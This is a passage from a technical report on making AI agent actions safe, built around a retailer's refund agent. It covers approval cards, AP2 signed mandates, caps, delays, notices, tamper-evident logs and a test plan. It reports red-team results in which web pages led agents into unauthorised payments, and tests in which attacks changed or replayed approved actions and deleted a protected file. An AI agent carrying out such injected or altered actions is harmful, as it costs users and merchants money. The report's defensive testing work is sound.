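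The researchers tested the Verifiable Action Card with 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. With no confirmation step, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded depending on the model, and 78% succeeded across the main set of models. A confirmation that repeated the web page's wording reduced that rate only to 72%, while the card reduced it to zero. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no confirmation.

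The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the approver was again a program that refused every action the card marked as high-risk. A tired person might click past the warning. In an attack that changed the payee after approval, the card had shown the correct payee, so the browser's final comparison stopped the payment, rather than the approver. Also, only two of the five models in the main set ran the full set of tests.

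ASU's binding is stricter because its digest covers every argument. The Verifiable Action Card compares only a few important fields, so it might miss a change to a delivery address, for example. The card also leaves no signature that an outsider could check, but it works on websites whose owners have done nothing to support agents.

Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that the card cannot help when the user has asked for the harmful action. The card protects the browser's owner, so a retailer cannot rely on it against a dishonest customer, who controls the browser and can switch to another.

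### Approvers who know what they are signing

Kodathala and colleagues likewise exclude a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the card shows truthfully. Suppose an employee signs an accurate card for a friend's $600 refund, knowing the claim is false. The harness pays the friend exactly $600, once. ASU has worked as designed, but the retailer has lost the money. Binding would stop the friend from raising the refund to $1,600 afterwards, but the employee could have signed for $1,600 to begin with.

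The signature is useful in an investigation, where the employee might say that the agent issued the refund by itself or that a colleague used his computer. Most of the runtimes in the audit recorded an approval as an unsigned entry that anyone with database access could have written, so their records would be little evidence against either claim. With ASU, an outside investigator can use the employee's public key to confirm that his passkey signed that particular refund. If the retailer required two approvals, each employee would have signed the same digest, and the record would identify both.

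A secret key shared by the employee and the retailer would not prove to outsiders that the employee approved the action, because the retailer could have created the approval itself. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey with a shared key in their model, each approval was still bound to one action and could be used only once, but it no longer gave outsiders proof.

### Denying one's own purchase

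Customers can also deny their own approvals. A customer can make a purchase and later report it as fraud to get the money back, which the payments industry calls first-party misuse. Shopping agents give such customers a new excuse, because they can say the agent bought the item without their permission. Sometimes that will be true, so the merchant and the bank need evidence of whether the customer approved the purchase.

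Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025 partly to supply that evidence. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how a purchase works when the user is present:

1. The merchant signs a list of the items and their price, called the checkout.
2. The shopping agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a digest of the same checkout.
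3. A "Trusted Surface", a screen with no language model behind it, shows the details to the user and obtains her approval, which produces the signed mandates.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates, complete the purchase and return signed receipts.

If the customer later disputes the purchase, an investigator recalculates the digest of the checkout and checks that both mandates match it. They then check that each receipt refers to the right mandate. A merchant could not use a mandate for a $600 espresso machine to justify a charge for a $1,600 one.

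In the first version of AP2, the signed mandate is the main evidence against a customer who falsely denies a purchase. It is also the main evidence against a customer who approves blue shoes without noticing that the agent should have picked red, because the mandate shows the blue shoes. This is only guidance, and each payment network decides who bears the loss.

Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2 resisted all the attacks on binding they ran. Its sample approval card was weaker, because it could show two different payees under the same name. A merchant that copied the sample card would have strong evidence of which payee the customer's mandate named, but weaker evidence that the customer could tell who that payee was.

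### Purchases approved in advance

A customer can also authorise a purchase before the agent has found it, for example by signing a mandate to buy a certain pair of shoes if the price falls below $100. The mandate names a key belonging to the agent, which the agent uses to sign the final purchase. AP2 recommends making such mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

The evidence then shows that the customer agreed to the limits and that the purchase stayed within them, but not that she saw the shoes. If the agent spends $140, the two signed records show the discrepancy and support her complaint.

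A user may sign limits she did not intend. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a case in which a user wanted to spend at most $50 on a camera but signed a mandate that allowed $80. The signature was valid, and the later $80 purchase complied with the mandate. AP2 protects a mandate from changes after signing, but misleading information can still affect what the user signs. The screen should therefore clearly show the exact maximum price and whether the mandate allows payment to any seller.

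Mandates also don't cover what happens after delivery. If a customer falsely says that her espresso machine arrived broken, her signature on the purchase doesn't contradict her, because she isn't denying that she bought it. The retailer could also ask her to sign the damage claim. That wouldn't prove the claim false, but it would stop her from saying later that the agent had invented it.

### What a signature cannot prove

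*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes proving that a key signed something from proving that a person understood and intended the result. Current methods can reliably prove that the key signed, but more cryptography cannot prove understanding or intent, because a signature looks the same whether the key's owner was willing, frightened or absent.

| What the approver says later | What the signed record shows | Evidence that might settle it |
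|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this refund." | A key registered to the approver signed it | Records of who registered the key, and when |
| "Someone had stolen my phone." | The key signed, but not who was holding the phone | A theft report and other activity on the phone |
| "My manager threatened me." | The key signed, but not why | Messages, witnesses and similar complaints |
| "The screen showed $600, not $1,600." | The key signed the digest of a $1,600 refund | A copy of the card and a record of the software that displayed it |

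Any of these statements could be true. If a bank treated every valid signature as final, a thief with a customer's phone and PIN could leave her with a loss she couldn't contest. The first version of AP2 avoids this by treating account takeover as a separate case, in which investigators look at how the person proved their identity during the session and when signing.

The retailer, which controls the page that displays the approval card, may also be the dishonest party. According to AP2, verified mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That is true only if the Trusted Surface displayed them accurately. In a dispute between the retailer and its employee, the record would be more convincing if an independent company had run the approval page.

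### Records that survive a dispute

Many organisations lack even basic records. In a 2026 survey cited by *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, only 28% said they could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification, lists what a signed receipt should contain, including the action and its arguments, the person the agent was working for, the rule that applied, the approver's identity and decision, the time, and the result. It also requires receipts for refused actions. The retailer could use these receipts to find an employee who turns down valid claims, or a customer who repeats a false claim until somebody approves it.

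A dishonest administrator might try to remove an incriminating entry. ASU makes this harder by linking each log entry to the one before it, so a missing or altered entry breaks the chain. It also protects the links with a secret key. An administrator who had that key could rebuild the whole log, so the retailer should regularly send a copy to someone outside the team that runs the system.

Evidence can also disappear for ordinary reasons. Aviv and colleagues warn that privacy rules may require a company to delete information that it later needs in a dispute, and that replacing old keys can make past signatures impossible to check. AP2 lets the companies involved decide how long to store evidence. The retailer should keep each public key, with a record of whose it was and when it was valid, for as long as anyone can still dispute a refund. Complete receipts may contain addresses and purchase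 details, so only staff who investigate disputes should have access to them.

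## Limiting losses and testing the system

Some hostile requests will get through even a well-designed approval system. An employee may approve a friend's false claim, or a thief may control the mailbox that receives a confirmation. The retailer therefore needs limits that apply no matter who approves the request.

Caps limit the loss even if no honest person reviews a refund. Delays, notices and reversals give a victim time to object. These measures help more when a thief is changing an account holder's email address than when a customer is lying to a retailer.

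### Caps on refunds

Suppose the agent can pay refunds of up to $50 without an employee's approval, and each account can receive three of these a month. The $80 refund for the coffee grinder, which the agent paid automatically in an earlier example, would now need an employee's approval. A dishonest customer with one account could take at most $150 a month, but someone who controls 1,000 accounts could take $150,000 a month.

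Let *m* be the largest automatic refund, *k* the number allowed per account each month, *N* the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *T* a monthly limit on all automatic refunds together. The most the attacker can take in a month is

min(*N* × *k* × *m*, *T*)

The retailer sets *k*, *m* and *T*, but the attacker chooses *N*, so only *T* gives a firm limit.

Accounts that share a payment card, phone number, device or delivery address should share one allowance. If the 1,000 accounts fell into 40 linked groups, the attacker could take only $6,000. This method can wrongly link students who live in one residence, and it can miss a careful criminal who uses different details for each account. Customers who exceed a shared allowance should therefore be referred to an employee instead of being refused.

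If honest refunds of up to $50 usually come to $12,000 a month, a monthly limit of $20,000 leaves room for a busy month. Attackers could use up that limit to block honest customers, so claims made after it is reached should also go to employees. A daily limit of $1,000 would stop attackers from using up the monthly limit in one day.

Singapore's banks have a similar problem with separate accounts. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to Launch Enhanced Safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* describes a rule under which seven large banks hold or reject a transfer if it would bring withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half of an account's balance. Adding up the withdrawals stops a thief from evading the rule with many small transfers. But according to the association's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025), the threshold applies to each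 account separately, so a thief could take just under half of every account a customer has at the bank without triggering the rule, though other fraud checks might detect the theft.

The retailer should also cap what each employee can approve, for example at $5,000 a day. The harness has to reserve room for each refund under any cap that applies before paying it. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both count as a customer's third refund.

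### Delays that the requester cannot shorten

Apple added a delay to the iPhone after thieves began watching people type their passcodes and then stealing their phones. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that, away from familiar places such as home or work, changing the Apple Account password requires a face or fingerprint check, an hour's wait and a second check. Turning off the protection requires the same steps, so a thief cannot remove the delay first. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) reports that Apple now turns the protection on by default for everyone.

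By default, the extra steps do not apply in familiar places, so a hostile relative who knows the passcode can avoid them by using the phone at home. Owners can choose to require the steps everywhere. The retailer should likewise keep its delay even when a request comes from the customer's usual device.

Banks delay payments mainly to protect customers from being tricked. In the UK, a bank can hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says the bank must notify the customer and cover any interest and charges the delay causes. This power does not extend to payers the bank suspects of dishonesty, although money laundering laws may apply. In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2026 would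 give banks legal protection when they delay suspect funds, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Singapore's hold lasts 24 hours. The customer can cancel the transfer during that time, and otherwise the bank releases it automatically. The bank sends the notice through the app or website used for the transfer, so a thief who controls the app would see it too. MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework* describes another rule that helps in that case, which is a wait of at least 12 hours after a login on a new device before anyone can carry out high-risk activities.

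The retailer has to decide what happens to a request that nobody answers in time. Singapore's banks let a held payment go ahead if the customer does nothing, while Jing's system refuses the request. Refusal is safer for a change of email address, because an account holder on holiday could otherwise lose her account by not checking her mail.

### Notices and reversal

A delay protects the account holder only if she learns about the change in time. NIST's guidelines on digital identity require account providers to support at least two notification addresses per account. When someone recovers an account, for example, the provider must notify all of these addresses, although it has to write to postal addresses only in certain cases. The notice must explain what to do if the recipient did not authorise the event.

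Login software may not, by default, warn an account's owner of every change to the contact details. Ory's *Notify previous addresses* describes a feature that an administrator must enable and that, by default, notifies only the addresses a change removed, so an intruder who added a new address and left the old one in place would not trigger a warning. The retailer should notify every email address and phone number that was on the account before the request.

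People may not know how to respond to a warning. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Golla and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 229 participants, some of whom received a notice about a login they had not made. People recognised legitimate logins but needed more help to stop malicious ones. The retailer's notice should therefore include a button that cancels the change and freezes the account. The button should work without a login, since a thief may have changed the password.

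Targeted warnings can persuade people to stop. In January and February 2026, police and banks in Singapore texted more than 2,100 suspected scam victims and stopped over 300 scams, about one for every seven people warned, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre and Five Banks Collaborate to Foil Over 300 Ongoing Scams* (2026). Some of those people might have realised what was happening without a message, so the effect of the warnings is uncertain.

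Reversal works well for a changed email address but badly for a payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of payment scams in the UK, found that the banks receiving the money returned only 16% of the value of victims' claims. Gan (2026) points out in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that scammers can quickly move money through many accounts.

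The retailer can let customers undo an email address change from their old address for 30 days. It should also freeze stored gift cards while the change is pending. For a large refund on a returned item, it is easier to wait until the delivery company has scanned the parcel than to recover the money later.

### When a delay is worth the trouble

Nobody has separately measured how much fraud these delays prevent. Frontier Economics estimated that payment scams in the UK fell by £73 million a year after regulators published large banks' fraud records and new rules required banks to reimburse victims. Eight firms reported adding holds or pauses, but firms also improved their monitoring and warnings. The firms provided no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they had delayed. Apple's page gives no estimate of the harm its delay has prevented.

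The harm that delays do to honest users is easier to see. The University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that people may have to wait an hour for routine technical help. Bankers told Frontier Economics that holding a business payment could disrupt payroll or a property purchase. In a New Zealand case described in Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*, a bank held up a customer's $500,000 payment for gold, and he said the price rose during the delay. The ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to check for fraud, but the customer accepted $1,500 for the bank's poor explanation of the delay.

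Exempting some actions from a delay reduces the burden on users but also gives attackers a way around it. Singapore's banks declined to exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, explained that scammers sometimes move money between a victim's accounts before taking it, and that a bank cannot confirm who owns an account elsewhere.

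The retailer can estimate whether a delay is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of requests that are hostile, *s* the share of those that the delay stops, *L* the loss from each, and *w* the cost of waiting to an honest customer. The delay is worthwhile if

*psL* > (1 − *p*)*w*

With the earlier invented figures of *p* = 0.001 and *L* = $5,000, and with *s* = 0.14 taken from the warnings in Singapore, waiting must cost an honest customer less than about $0.70. That is plausible for a change of email address, because the customer can keep shopping while she waits. For a $50 refund, the limit is less than one cent, and even that is too high because a false refund claim has no account holder to cancel it. Caps are better protection for small refunds.

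Some customers cannot wait, and others have lost access to their old address. Singapore's banks let people verify urgent transfers at branches, cash machines or contact centres, according to Fintech News Singapore. The retailer needs a similar route, run by trained staff. It should be slower than the chat and have the same caps, or attackers will use it to avoid the other checks.

### Logs that neither requester nor approver can edit

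If the harness enforces monthly limits by counting the refunds in its log, a refund missing from the log does not count toward the customer's limit. The harness should be able to add entries, but nobody who requests or approves refunds should be able to change or delete them.

Linked entries and an outside copy, described earlier, expose edits to the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the outside copy needs to hold only the latest link. The design can also erase old personal details without breaking the chain, because the links cover digests of those details. An investigator could still confirm that someone approved a refund, but could no longer see an erased photograph of the broken grinder.

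A linked log can be intact and still be missing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omitted or invented records. A linked log that the harness kept about itself exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The retailer should therefore compare its log with the payment company's records every day to check that each payment matches exactly one permitted refund.

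Records can also disappear without an attacker. In the September 2026 study of a governed agent described earlier, Jing had several programs write to the log at the same time. The log lost 9.66% of records with two programs, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were incomplete.

Jing fixed this by making each program lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until it was saved to disk. With up to eight programs writing at once, no entries were lost in five repetitions at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The loss percentages come from one log on one machine, so they do not predict what a retailer's database would lose. But Jing's main benchmark, which ran actions one at a time, had recorded every step, so a retailer that tested refunds only one at a time could miss the same fault.

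### A test procedure

Jing found four defects by running tests and none by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the system refuse two kinds of request, and in the overall results these refusals looked like extra caution. Tests can also do damage. Two of Jing's attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing restored. The retailer should run all its tests except the planted claims on a copy of the shop that cannot move real money.

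The pass criteria below are examples that the retailer should adjust to its own losses.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, different person | Request a refund from the account that placed the order and from another account | The entitled customer succeeds in at least 95% of pairs, and the other never does |
| Persistent customers | Have simulated customers argue for forbidden refunds, and have matched honest customers ask for permitted ones | No forbidden change in 300 independent attacks, and at least 95% of honest customers succeed |
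| Planted claims | Put false and valid claims with known answers into the employees' real queue | Employees stop at least 80% of the false claims and refuse at most 5% of the valid ones |
| Colluding approver | Tell an approver to accept an accomplice's claims and try to evade the limits | The loss stays within every cap, and the log identifies the approver |
| Changed action | Change the amount, order or destination after approval, or use the approval again | No changed or repeated refund runs |
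| Simultaneous requests | Send 1,000 requests from linked accounts at once | No cap fails, and the log matches the payments |
| Stolen account | Change an email address while another tester plays the account holder | The notice arrives, and the account holder can cancel the change |

The paired and persistent tests can be based on SudoBench and TACT-Bench, described earlier. Testers should check what changed in the database rather than rely on what the agent said. In TACT-Bench, Hashemi Rad and colleagues required details such as the refund destination to match exactly, but allowed different wording in a written reason.

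The payment service must recognise planted claims and never pay them, but employees must not be able to tell them from real ones. Employees should know that the retailer uses planted claims, but not when. The claims should also be rare, because frequent ones would make employees more alert. If one review in 100 contains a planted false claim, employees will be tested 100 times in 10,000 reviews. If they stopped 80 of those claims, the true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%.

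A dishonest employee can refuse every planted claim and still approve a friend's, so a good catch rate does not show that the employees are honest. The collusion test therefore assumes that some false claims will succeed. It measures how much the pair can take and checks whether they can raise a limit, choose their own claims or remove a record.

Testers should try several ways of changing an approved action. Jing tried seven, and two deleted a decoy file before a fix to the binding stopped all seven. The system initially blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts, such as reusing an approval. Making each approval valid for only one use raised this to 100%.

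### How many tests are enough

A system can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If each test fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If 300 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a system with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 4.9% chance of passing them all. With 30 clean tests, the bound is about 10%. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the retailer should run a new set of tests, because repeating only the failed case would not show whether the fix had caused another problem.

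Small variations on one attack do not count as independent tests. TACT-Bench has 2,024 hostile tasks, but they come from 17 families of scenarios. After a perfect score, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.15% if every task were independent, but about 16% if each family counted as one test. The retailer also learns little from repeating an identical request to a fixed rule, which should give the same answer every time.

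Even 300 independent tests support a failure rate "below 1%" only for attacks like those tested. An attacker may invent a different kind of attack or keep trying. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the retailer still needs the caps.

### Specification for the refund agent

This specification combines the limits above with the checks from earlier sections. The amounts are examples for a shop that usually pays about $12,000 a month in legitimate refunds of up to $50 each.

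| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Access | The agent can look up the logged-in customer's orders, without the home address, and propose refunds and email changes. It has no payment credentials. |
| Policy gate | The harness refuses refunds on other customers' orders, refunds above the amount still refundable, and destinations other than the order's payment methods or gift cards already on the account. Nobody can override these rules in the chat. |
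| Refunds up to $50 | The harness pays after the customer confirms, up to three times a month for each group of linked accounts. |
| Total automatic refunds | The limits are $1,000 a day and $20,000 a month. Further claims go to an employee. |
| All other refunds | A randomly assigned employee decides, using the shop's own records. Refunds above $1,000 need two employees who decide separately. |
| Approvers | Nobody can approve their own request or more than $5,000 a day. If nobody answers within a day, the claim goes to another employee. |
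| Approval | Each approval covers one exact refund, expires and works once. The harness checks the policy and caps again just before paying. |
| Email changes | The account holder must confirm through a contact address that has been on the account for at least 30 days. The change then waits 24 hours, during which stored gift cards stay frozen. |
| Notice and reversal | Every earlier email address and phone number receives a notice with a button to cancel the change and freeze the account. The old address can undo the change for 30 days. |
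| Manual route | Trained staff handle lost addresses, urgent cases and appeals within three working days, under the same caps. |
| Records | The harness logs every request, refusal, approval and payment where support staff cannot edit them. A separate team compares the log with the payment company's records daily. |
| Emergency stop | A broken cap or an unexplained payment suspends automatic refunds until staff have investigated. |
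| Changes to the rules | Two people outside customer service must approve any change to the limits or the list of approvers. |
| Testing | The system must pass every test before launch and after any change to the model, instructions, tools or rules. Planted claims continue throughout the year. |
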